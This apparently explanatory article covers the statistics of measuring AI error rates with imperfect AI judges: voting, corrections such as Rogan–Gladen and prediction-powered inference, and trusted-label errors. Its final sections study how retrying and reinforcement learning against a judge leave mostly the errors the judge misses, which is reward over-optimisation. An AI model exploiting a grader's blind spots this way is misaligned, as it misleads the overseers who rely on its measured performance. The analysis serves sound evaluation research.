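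Unclear standards are harder to spot, because each judge may be carefully applying its own reading. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated requests that force a model to trade one value against another. In one, the user wants a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift gadgets, with no moral lesson. Five OpenAI models answered, and three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) decided whether each answer complied with the OpenAI Model Spec, OpenAI's published standard for how its models should behave. Each judge had the full text of the standard and could answer "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous".

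Any two of the judges agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two judges, was 0.42. These figures imply that the judges would have agreed about 48% of the time by chance. If every answer had one right verdict, the judges must have been wrong at least 15% of the time on average. But Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different interpretations of the standard's principles and wording, so "wrong" may be too strong for many of these verdicts.

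The disagreement has a large effect on the measured result. Zhang and colleagues counted how often all five OpenAI models received a verdict of "non-compliant" or "ambiguous" in the scenarios where their answers differed most. The figure was 9.7% by majority vote and 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. The models' answers and the written standard were the same in both counts, so anyone who reports only that "AI judges checked compliance with the Model Spec" leaves out the rule for combining the judges' verdicts, which can change the result fivefold.

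Judges can also agree because a standard is too vague to exclude much. Zhang and colleagues found scenarios in which the models took very different approaches and all passed. They suggest clarifying vague principles with definitions, examples and explicit guidance on borderline cases. This should raise agreement by changing what counts as an error, so error rates from before and after the revision aren't comparable.

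*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that when a question has more than one right verdict, the way researchers collect human ratings can decide which AI judge looks best. The judges that do best under one method can be among the worst under another, because people and AI judges resolve ambiguity differently when they have to pick a single option. In an invented example, human raters label 100 replies "harmful" or "safe". The right label is clear for 60 of them. The raters think either label is defensible for the other 40, but if they have to choose, they say "harmful" to be cautious. AI judge A also says "harmful" for those 40, while AI judge B says "safe" and is marked wrong on all of them, even though the raters consider that label defensible.

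| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on the 60 clear replies | 50 | 58 |
| Matches on the 40 borderline replies, if raters must pick one label | 40 | 0 |
| Matches on the 40 borderline replies, if raters may mark both | 40 | 40 |
| Total if raters must pick one | 90 | 58 |
| Total if raters may mark both | 90 | 98 |

Judge A scores much better when the raters have to pick one label, even though it makes five times as many mistakes on the replies that have a right answer. A developer who chose judge A for its score would get a higher miss rate or false-alarm rate on those replies. But if the platform's policy were to treat every borderline reply as harmful, the 40 borderline replies would also have a right answer, and judge A's higher score would be justified.

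### Do more judges help?

If one judge is unreliable, the natural response is to ask several and take a majority vote. Suppose each judge is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent. A jury of three reaches the right verdict if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). With p = 80%, that is 51.2% + 38.4% = 89.6%. For any odd number K of judges, the general formula adds up the ways in which more than half can be right:

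$$P_K=\sum_{k>K/2}\binom{K}{k}p^k(1-p)^{K-k}$$

With five judges, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the jury grows. (If p is below 50%, adding judges makes the jury worse.) This is a version of a result from the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet, and it makes juries seem like an easy way to get excellent verdicts from mediocre judges.

Yang and colleagues tested the prediction by asking one AI model the same question several times and taking a vote of its answers. The independence formula was typically off by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, because the votes were not independent. A model that misjudges a pair of replies once will usually misjudge it again. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of LLMBar pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

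They then used a formula that allows for this correlation. It gives each question its own probability q that a vote on it will be right. Some questions are easy, with q near 1, and others mislead the model nearly every time, with q near 0. The average of q over all the questions is p, and a number ρ between 0 and 1 describes how widely q varies between questions. Mathematically, q follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1:

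$$q\sim\text{Beta}\big(ps,\,(1-p)s\big),\qquad s=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

The votes on any one question are still independent, so we can find the jury's accuracy on that question by replacing p with q in the formula for $P_K$. Averaging this accuracy over the questions gives the corrected prediction. As ρ approaches 0, the questions become equally hard and the corrected prediction approaches the original one. As ρ approaches 1, the judge becomes either always right or always wrong on each question, so extra votes don't improve accuracy. The table gives the corrected accuracy for a judge that is right 80% of the time.

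| Number of votes | ρ = 0 (independent) | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 85.1% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 87.2% | 80.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 92.0% | 80.9% |

On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues estimated ρ at between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models and between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. The right-hand column is therefore the realistic one, and a developer would gain less than one percentage point from unlimited votes. An unlimited jury gets a question right whenever q is above one half, so its accuracy is limited by the share of questions the model usually gets wrong.

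With the correction, the typical prediction error fell to 0.8 points on LLMBar and 0.4 on PandaLM. Some of that improvement was to be expected, since Yang and colleagues estimated ρ from the juries' own votes. A developer can use the corrected forecast to see that the jury isn't worth the money, but the correction doesn't make the jury more accurate. To estimate ρ, the developer has to know which votes were mistakes, so the method requires correct answers for at least some questions.

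### Different models, same mistakes

Yang and colleagues also tried juries of different models, but these too did worse than they would have if the jurors' errors were independent. All the jurors had the same prompt, which may have led them into the same errors. Their errors are also likely to overlap because developers train their models on much of the same text and because some questions are misleading.

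In *TASTE*, several models made the same mistake. The researchers and the models received the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models still gave the question too much weight. Their explanations suggested that the question drove their choice 42% of the time when two proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. When Baig and colleagues hid the question from the models, accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs. Hiding the question seems to have reduced the mistake, which a vote among these models would probably have kept because they shared it.

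Research on AI agents supports this. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Xiaofei Zhang, 2026) cites a study in which Li and colleagues had AI systems choose actions from a list. The errors of 14 competent systems were concentrated on the same 141 situations. Choosing an action isn't the same as judging an answer, but if 14 AI judges tend to make errors on the same cases, together they provide much less evidence than 14 independent judges would.

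In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had two AI judges debate each LLMBar pair for up to three rounds, and some weak judges improved greatly. Qwen3-4B, which scores 61.7% alone, reached 89.7% in debates with GLM-5.1. But GLM-5.1 scores 90% alone, so the simplest explanation is that the weaker model adopted the stronger one's verdicts. Equally strong judges gained little from debating each other. The program also recorded a vote for the first reply whenever it couldn't read a judge's opening verdict, and it didn't record how often that happened, so Yang and colleagues don't treat the gains as evidence that deliberation works.

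### Composite standards

Medical researchers have long had to combine several imperfect tests when no good reference standard exists. A composite reference standard combines them with a fixed, transparent rule that anyone can apply, for example that a patient has the disease if any of three tests is positive. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues explain that the new test should not be part of the composite, since it would help to confirm its own results. The equivalent mistake in AI evaluation is to include the model being tested among its own judges.

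*Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) shows that adding tests to a composite reference standard can make it worse, which can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate the accuracy of the new test. The next table illustrates this with AI judges. Each judge misses 30% of wrong outputs and rejects 5% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent. Of 1,000 outputs, 40 are wrong, so the true error rate is 4%.

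| Rule for rejecting an output | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs rejected | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge rejects it | 12 | 48 | 7.6% |
| Any of three judges rejects it | 1 | 137 | 17.6% |
| At least two of three reject it | 9 | 7 | 3.8% |
| All three reject it | 26 | 0 | 1.4% |

Under the "any" rule, going from one judge to three more than doubles the number of wrong verdicts, from 60 to 138. Each extra judge catches a few more errors but adds dozens of false alarms. Majority voting does much better here, but only because the judges are independent. A safety team might still choose the "any" rule to decide which outputs to withhold, because it misses only one wrong output in 40, but it is a very poor way to measure the error rate.

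Composite standards also make results hard to compare between studies, because the estimates depend on how common the disease is or, in AI evaluation, how common wrong outputs are. In the example, suppose the developer used the "any" rule to evaluate a new judge that made no mistakes. Of the 176 outputs that the composite rejects, the new judge would reject only the 39 that are really wrong, so it would appear to detect 22% of errors. If 400 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the same judge would appear to detect 82%. According to *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, the underlying problem is that a composite classifies every patient as "diseased" or "healthy" and ignores the uncertainty in that classification.

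### Latent class models

Latent class models keep that uncertainty by treating each patient's true state as unobserved ("latent"). They use the pattern of test results to estimate how common the disease is and how often each test errs. A simple case shows how the same method can estimate how often judges are wrong without knowing any of the right answers.

Suppose two judges, Ana and Ben, check the same outputs and never reject a correct one. Ana finds 40 errors and Ben finds 30, and 20 errors are on both lists. Ben found half of the errors that Ana found. If his chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether she found it, he has probably found about half of all the errors, so there should be about 60. Together they found 50, which leaves about 10 that they both missed.

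That argument assumes the judges are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether an output is wrong, one judge's verdict gives no further information about the other's. Suppose there are 40 more errors that neither judge can detect, such as the ones in Welsh. The total rises from 60 to 100, but the two lists stay the same, and so does the estimate.

If judges can also raise false alarms, a model of three judges has seven unknowns: the true error rate, and a miss rate and false-alarm rate for each judge. Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts, but the shares of those patterns add up to 100%, so only seven of the shares are independent. Those seven are just enough to solve for the unknowns, assuming the judges are better than chance, but none are left to check whether the judges' mistakes were independent.

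Suppose a developer uses three copies of the earlier judge, which rejected 20 of 1,000 answers when 40 were wrong. If the copies always give the same verdict, all three reject the same 20 answers and accept the other 980. A latent class model that assumes the judges err independently can fit these verdicts perfectly with a true error rate of 2% and three flawless judges. The judges' shared mistakes therefore count as evidence of their accuracy. Three AI judges whose verdicts overlap less would distort the estimates less, but in the same direction as long as they miss the same errors.

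Statisticians have developed many latent class models that allow tests to err together, and *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* recommends such models over composites. They use more of the information in the data and require researchers to state their assumptions about shared errors. But Umemneku Chikere and colleagues point to studies in which models with different assumptions about dependence fitted the data well yet produced different estimates of the tests' accuracy. So a developer can't tell from a good fit which estimate to believe. Bayesian versions can draw on outside information, such as expert opinion or earlier studies of the tests, but their estimates then depend partly on how good that information is. For AI judges, the most useful outside information would be a sample of outputs that someone has checked by a more reliable method, including some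 that every judge accepted.

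## Can the error rate be corrected for a faulty judge?

A developer who knows the judge's miss rate m and false-alarm rate f can work backwards from the measured error rate r to the true one. Solving the earlier equation for ε gives

$$\hat{\varepsilon}=\frac{r-f}{1-m-f}$$

where the hat marks an estimate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978, as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Subtracting f removes the rejections that even a flawless system would get. Dividing by 1 − m − f then undoes the shrinkage that the judge's mistakes cause.

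For the judge with m = 30% and f = 10%, which measured an error rate of 11.2%, the formula gives 1.2%/0.6 = 2%, the true rate. For the judge that missed 60% of wrong answers, rejected about 0.4% of correct ones and measured 2%, it gives 4%, which is also the true rate. Both corrections are exact because m and f are given in the examples, whereas in practice somebody has to estimate them.

### Why low error rates are the hardest to correct

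Suppose r is 11.2% and the developer's estimate of f is slightly off.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|
| 9% | 3.6% |
| 10% (the true value) | 2.0% |
| 11% | 0.3% |
| 12% | Below zero |

A one-point mistake in f can make a 2% error rate look like 0.3%. When the error rate is this low, r and f are nearly equal, so a small mistake in either is large compared with the difference between them. If the true error rate were 25%, the same mistake would move the estimate only to about 24% or 26%.

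Mistakes about m change the result much less here. Taking m as 20% gives a corrected rate of 1.7%, and taking it as 40% gives 2.4%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for small mistakes, a percentage point of error in m biases the result ε/(1 − ε) times as much as a percentage point of error in f. At a true rate of 2%, that ratio is 1 to 49. But m still matters when false alarms are rare. If the developer in the 4% example had measured m on a weaker system and got 30%, the corrected rate would be 2.3%.

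How many trusted labels does it take to fix f to within one point? For a 95% interval, the usual formula gives

$$\frac{1.96^2\times 0.1\times 0.9}{0.01^2}\approx 3{,}500$$

The experts would therefore have to confirm about 3,500 correct outputs, and the corrected error rate could still be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%. Narrowing that range to half a percentage point either way would take about 37,000 confirmed correct outputs. If the experts instead counted the errors in 3,500 randomly chosen outputs, they would find about 70 and know the error rate to within half a percentage point. A random sample of about 300 would match the precision of the corrected estimate. With a judge this poor and errors this rare, the developer would do better to ignore the judge and have the experts count errors in a random sample.

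### Choosing which outputs to label

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen estimate for AI judges and supply a confidence interval for it. The developer estimates m and f from a calibration set, so the interval has to allow for three sources of chance variation. If the judge marks n test outputs, and the calibration set has $n_c$ correct outputs and $n_w$ wrong ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

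$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-\varepsilon)^2\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n_c}+\varepsilon^2\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n_w}}{(1-m-f)^2}$$

The three terms in the numerator come from the test, the false-alarm rate f and the miss rate m. With 1,000 test outputs and a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs, the 2% estimate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from f and less than a thousandth from m, so having the judge mark a million more outputs would barely narrow the margin.

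An equal split therefore wastes labels. Lee and colleagues have the developer first label about ten outputs of each kind to estimate m and f roughly, then divide the remaining labels to shorten the interval. For this judge, their rule would put about 164 of the 200 labels on correct outputs, which cuts the margin to about eight points. This split is practical for a good system, since nearly every output an expert labels will be correct.

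In simulations with this judge, 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration outputs, the intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, as they should. Ordinary intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did. Lee and colleagues also corrected six models' Chatbot Arena win rates as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. Those intervals contained the win rate from human votes at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

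The method treats the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that the humans agree, or that a procedure fixed in advance has settled any disagreements. When people disagree because the question has no single right answer, they suggest that the target may have to be the full distribution of human verdicts.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimate uses the experts' labels only to learn about the judge. If the experts labelled a random sample of the test outputs, it throws away something valuable, namely how many of those outputs they found wrong. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from that count:

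$$\hat{\varepsilon}=e+\lambda\,(r-r_s)$$

Here e is the share of the sample that the experts found wrong, $r_s$ is the share of it that the judge rejected, and r is the share that the judge rejected in the much larger full test. If the judge rejected more of the sample than of the full test, the sample was probably a little worse than average, so the formula lowers the experts' figure. In the original version, λ is 1. A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate, so a poor judge gets little weight.

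Suppose the experts find 22 errors in 1,000 outputs, and the judge rejects 12% of that sample but 11.2% of the full test. With λ = 1, the estimate is 2.2% − 0.8% = 1.4%. For a judge with m = 30% and f = 10%, the best λ is about 0.12, which gives an estimate of 2.1%.

The next table compares the methods for that judge. In each case the true error rate is 2%, the judge has marked an unlimited number of outputs, and experts have labelled 1,000 of them.

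| Use of the 1,000 expert labels | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen estimate | ±3.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±1.9 |
| Experts' count alone | ±0.87 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±0.84 |
| Experts' count, with a third of the labels spent on rejected outputs | ±0.68 |

The last row shows that the judge is most useful for choosing which outputs the experts check. The outputs it rejects contain 14 of every 20 errors, so the experts learn more by checking extra rejections and then weighting the rejected and accepted groups by their true sizes. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats the problem as a survey, with cheap judge ratings for every output and expensive expert ratings for a chosen subset. Before the evaluation begins, a developer can use its formulas to decide how many of each to collect.

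According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, the Rogan–Gladen estimate can beat the experts' count only if the judge is accurate enough. A judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs must be right more than about 85% of the time even at the most favourable error rate, 50%, and about 98% of the time at an error rate of 2%. None of the seven judges they assessed on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though the strongest, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where judging is easier.

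### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it marks, no unbiased method of combining its verdicts with a random sample of trusted labels can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. This limit holds however many of the judge's verdicts the developer collects.

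The limit is less surprising if we consider a system that gets 20 of 1,000 outputs wrong. A judge that accepts everything is right on 980 outputs, the same as the system, but its verdicts provide no information. Another judge with the same accuracy could catch all 20 errors but also reject 20 good outputs. That is about as informative as a judge with this accuracy can be, yet half of its rejections are false alarms. With its verdicts, 1,000 expert labels would be as useful as about 1,960 labels alone. Both judges agree with the truth on 98% of outputs, which is why Dorner and colleagues warn that a high agreement rate is a poor guide to how many labels a judge will save.

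The savings in their experiments were usually well below the limit. With ordinary yes-or-no verdicts, they exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a verdict helped somewhat, but not enough to exceed the limit for systems as good as the judge.

The theorem allows for larger savings when the judge is far more accurate than the system, which may happen when checking is much easier than doing, as with multiplying two factors to check a factorisation. The limit also assumes that the experts label a random sample, so it doesn't cover the strategy of checking extra rejections. However, Dorner and colleagues found that combining such strategies with prediction-powered inference rarely saved more than another factor of two. Adding judges seems less promising. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026)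 found that nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

This matters most for a new system that may be better than any available judge. The developer still needs at least half as many expert labels as they would without a judge.

### When the calibration outputs differ from the test outputs

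The two correction methods fail in different circumstances. The Rogan–Gladen estimate requires m and f to be the same in the calibration and test sets, but it allows the share of wrong outputs to differ. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 requires the average gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth to be the same in both sets, and that gap normally changes when the share of wrong outputs changes.

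A developer might deliberately build a calibration set in which half the outputs are wrong, to see more of the judge's misses. The judge with m = 30% and f = 10% rejects 40% of this set, ten points below the true error rate of 50%. Prediction-powered inference adds those ten points to the 11.2% from the test, which gives an estimated error rate of 21.2%. The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 2%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where their estimator was the only one of five that stayed unbiased when the calibration set's accuracy differed from the test's.

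Their advantage disappears if the judge behaves differently on the two sets. For example, the judge might reject long answers more often, and the test might contain more of them. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating m and f separately for short and long answers and then combining the results, but this works only for differences that someone has thought of. A random sample of the test outputs avoids the problem because it differs from the full test only by chance, in length and in every other respect.

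### One calibration set for several systems

Labels are expensive, so it is tempting to measure m and f once and reuse them for every new system. James Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows how badly this can go. Fiedler proposes checking Youden's J, a standard summary of a diagnostic test's quality, before trusting any correction:

$$J=1-m-f$$

A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that rejects correct and wrong outputs equally often has a J of 0. J is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so dividing by it multiplies any mistake in the numerator by 1/J. When J is 0.1, a one-point mistake in f puts the corrected error rate off by about ten points.

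If a developer measures the judge on system B and applies the results to system A, the estimate of A's error rate will be off by

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon_A)(f_A-f_B)-\varepsilon_A(m_A-m_B)}{J_B}$$

however many labels the developer collects. Prediction-powered inference offers no escape. Fiedler proves that for it to work with another system's labels, λ has to equal 1/J, and the formula then turns into Rogan and Gladen's.

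Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, answered 717 biology questions. An AI judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct one, and the benchmark's key supplied the truth. Gemma was in fact better by 4.8 percentage points. The judge rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's, and it missed more than 60% of both models' errors. (Some of the false alarms may have been fair criticism, because a model can reach the right letter by bad reasoning.)

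In the shared-calibration test, Fiedler treated Qwen as an existing system with labels and Gemma as a newcomer without any. The judge rejected 30.1% of Gemma's answers. With the rates measured on Qwen, the correction gives

$$\frac{30.1\%-1.2\%}{0.383}\approx 75\%$$

Gemma's true error rate was 23.4%. The formula counted the judge's many false alarms as real errors and then multiplied them by more than 2.5 because J was low. The table shows how this affects the comparison.

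| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels used for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a result that was already in the wrong direction much worse, and its interval excluded the true value by a wide margin. Separate labels removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen interval became too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern.

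Fiedler recommends measuring J for each system and reporting the difference with an interval. This clearly exposed the problem in biology, where J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. But the developer has to label outputs from both systems to measure J, so the judge saves no labelling in the first comparison. A shared correction can also mislead when the check finds no clear difference. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 15.6.

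The formula for the bias suggests that, when errors are rare, comparing the judge's false-alarm rates on the two systems is a better check than comparing J. The bias is then roughly the difference in those rates divided by J, and two systems can have the same J even if the judge raises more false alarms on one and misses more errors on the other. In mathematics, the judge rejected 11.3% of Gemma's correct answers and 5.3% of Qwen's, and the interval for that difference did exclude zero.

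### Showing that the error rate is below a limit

A safety argument often needs only an upper limit on the error rate, such as "the system errs on fewer than 4% of outputs". *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test of such a limit that allows for an imperfect judge. The test first converts the limit on ε into a limit on r. For a judge with m = 30% and f = 10%, a true rate of 4% would produce a measured rate of 12.4%, so the developer has to show that r is convincingly below 12.4%.

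With m and f known exactly and 100,000 verdicts from the judge, a measured rate below about 12.2% would support the 4% claim. If the developer has to estimate m and f from 1,000 expert labels, the threshold drops to about 10.8%. A system that errs 2% of the time has a measured rate of 11.2%, so it would usually fail the test even though its true error rate is half the limit. Feng and colleagues call the loss from not knowing m and f the "oracle gap", and they found it in every practical method they compared. The developer would again do better without the judge, because the experts would find about 20 errors in their 1,000 outputs, and any count up to 29 supports the claim. Feng and colleagues work out which judges are good enough for their test to beat a direct count.

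Sometimes a developer can't state m and f but can give limits for them. If m is between 20% and 40% and f is between 9% and 11%, then a measured rate of 11.2% is compatible with true rates from 0.3% to 4.3%, before allowing for chance. The upper figure combines the highest m with the lowest f. A developer who can't rule out f = 0 is left with

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{r}{1-m_{\max}}$$

which comes to about 19% here. That is a poor result, but it doesn't depend on f, the quantity that caused most of the trouble above.

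Shen and colleagues combine limits of this kind with data. Their method looks for the values of ε, m and f that make the observed verdicts most probable, while keeping m and f inside chosen intervals. This stops a small calibration set from producing implausible values of m and f. The intervals could come from outside knowledge, but in their experiments they calculate them from the calibration set's human labels, so the method still needs human labels. They use 75% intervals, which leave out the true value about a quarter of the time. When that happens, the estimate is biased, and more data won't necessarily remove the bias.

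They accept this in return for less random variation. The average squared error fell by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The reductions were largest when labels were scarce. They are useful to someone who wants a good estimate on average, but an estimate that may be slightly too low for reasons that can't be detected from the data is harder to accept for a safety claim.

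### What if the trusted labels are wrong?

All these methods except latent class models treat some set of labels as the truth. If those labels are wrong, the correction accurately estimates the error rate measured against them, which can differ from the true error rate. Latent class models don't need such labels, but they have to assume how the judges' mistakes are related.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, measured the effect on systems that turn questions into database queries and can decline to answer when unsure. They had the system write 50 queries for each question and measured its confidence as the largest share of queries that returned the same result. They then used conformal risk control, a method that chooses a confidence threshold from labelled examples, to keep the chance of returning a wrong answer to 10% or less. The method guarantees this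 limit on average for new questions of the same kind, provided that the labels are right.

The usual way to label an answer is to run the system's query and a reference query on the benchmark's one database and compare the results. A wrong query can pass this check by luck. For example, a query for orders placed in 2024 and a query for orders placed since 2024 return the same rows if the database has no orders after 2024. When two SQL experts judged the answers of two systems without seeing the automatic labels, the risk was 20.0% for one system and 17.2% for the other. The method's guarantee held when errors were counted using the automatic labels, but not when they were counted using the experts' judgements.

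A stricter reference standard, the benchmark's test suite, didn't solve the problem. The suite compares queries on several databases, and across four systems its estimates of the risk were 2.7 to 10.2 points higher than those from the single-database labels. But the experts judged only about 37% of the answers it rejected to be wrong, and they found errors in 15% to 18% of those it accepted. Its estimate of the risk was lower than the experts' for one system and higher for the other. Many of the mistaken rejections came from faults in the benchmark, and Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of its 508 questions have a defective reference query. A developer who used the test suite as the trusted source to correct the single-database labels would have precisely estimated how often the test suite rejects answers, rather than how often the answers are wrong.

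Zhang, in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, proposes stating the source of the labels with every statistical guarantee. Under this proposal, the certificate would guarantee at most a 10% risk that an answer fails the single-database comparison. Liu and colleagues add that a developer should report the risk under both sets of labels and audit the benchmark before treating the difference between them as a difference in wrong answers.

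Expert labels have the same weakness to a smaller degree. If experts miss a fifth of the errors in a system with a 2% error rate, and never reject a correct output, the corrected rate will settle at 1.6%. If they catch every error but wrongly reject 1% of correct outputs, it will settle at about 3%. By the earlier limit, with η now the share of outputs that the experts get wrong, even a perfect correction only places the true error rate within η of the corrected one. If the experts could be wrong on as many as 1% of outputs, a corrected rate of 0.5% is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%.

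## What if the system is trained or selected to satisfy the judge?

Using a judge to improve a system can make the judge's measured miss rate obsolete, even if the developer measured it with excellent expert labels. If the system retries until the judge accepts its output, or if training rewards whatever the judge accepts, the errors the judge misses make up a growing share of those that remain, even if nobody is trying to fool the judge.

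### Retrying until the judge accepts

Suppose only 1% of an AI system's attempts at a hard problem are right. The judge accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, so m and f are both 5%. The system makes fresh attempts until the judge accepts one, then submits that answer.

Of every 10,000 attempts, 100 are right, and the judge accepts 95 of them. It also accepts 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. The probability that an accepted answer is wrong is therefore

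$$\frac{0.99\times 0.05}{0.99\times 0.05+0.01\times 0.95}=\frac{495}{590}\approx 84\%$$

Earlier rejections don't change this, because the attempts are independent. If the developer has the same judge mark the submitted answers, and it repeats its verdicts, the measured error rate is zero. The judge itself hasn't changed, but its miss rate on these answers is 100%, because it had already accepted all of them.

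Retrying did help, since 16% of the submitted answers are right compared with 1% of the attempts. For a system that is right half the time, retrying with this judge would cut the errors from 50% to 5%. The submitted answers are least reliable on the hardest problems, where retrying is most tempting. If the system can't solve a problem at all, every answer it submits is wrong. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, the judge's miss rate would have to be about 0.01% for 99% of the submitted answers to be right.

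### What repeated training does to the miss rate

Reinforcement learning (RL) applies this kind of selection repeatedly. A model makes many attempts, a judge (usually called a grader in RL) scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what happens to m. At first, 60% of a system's answers are correct, 39% contain plain errors and 1% contain hidden errors, which this judge never notices. The judge accepts 95% of the correct answers, 5% of those with plain errors and all of those with hidden errors. In each new round, the system produces the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as they had among the answers accepted in the previous round.

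| Rounds of training | True error rate | Measured error rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 7% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 7.8% | 37% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 4.9% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 4.4% | 4.8% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 18% | 4.1% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 74% | 1.3% | Almost 100% |

The miss rate rises sharply because training removes the errors the judge can detect and leaves the ones it misses. A developer who applied the Rogan–Gladen correction after round 3, using the values of m and f from before training, would estimate an error rate slightly below zero.

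The true error rate falls steeply at first, which is why developers train systems this way. It rises later because the judge accepts hidden errors slightly more often than correct answers. If the judge accepted 95% of both, the true error rate would settle at about 1.6%. The training would succeed, but the old miss rate would still be useless.

### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a similar pattern in language models. Their judges were reward models, which are AI models trained to predict which of two replies people will prefer. Because human verdicts would have cost too much, they treated the verdicts of one large reward model as correct and trained smaller reward models on them. They then raised a language model's score from a smaller reward model, either by RL or by generating n replies and keeping the one with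 the highest score. As they did so, its score from the large reward model rose at first and then fell.

For keeping the best of n replies, the gain in the true score followed the formula

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the system's replies have moved from its original ones. The constant α describes how quickly the true score improves at first, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces the gain. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. For RL, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

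Random noise in the judge's scores doesn't explain the decline. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. If a reply scores 4 points above average, its expected true quality is 2 points above average, because half of the apparent advantage is noise. Selecting for higher scores would still improve true quality, but by less than the scores suggest. For true quality to fall, there must be another cause, such as the judge scoring certain bad replies above good ones.

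*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same problem in newer methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the stand-in for the truth. The formula for over-optimisation in RL fitted these methods too, and correcting for a bias towards long replies didn't fix the problem.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved for a simplified model that the gain available from M comparisons grows roughly with the square root of log M, so more data helps only slowly. Even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise their upper limit on the gain by only about 40%. They advise developers to let the KL divergence grow in proportion to log M, since going further risks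 over-optimisation. In their experiments, the formula fitted well for three sizes of reward model, though a large reward model again served as the ground truth.

### Wrong answers that convince people

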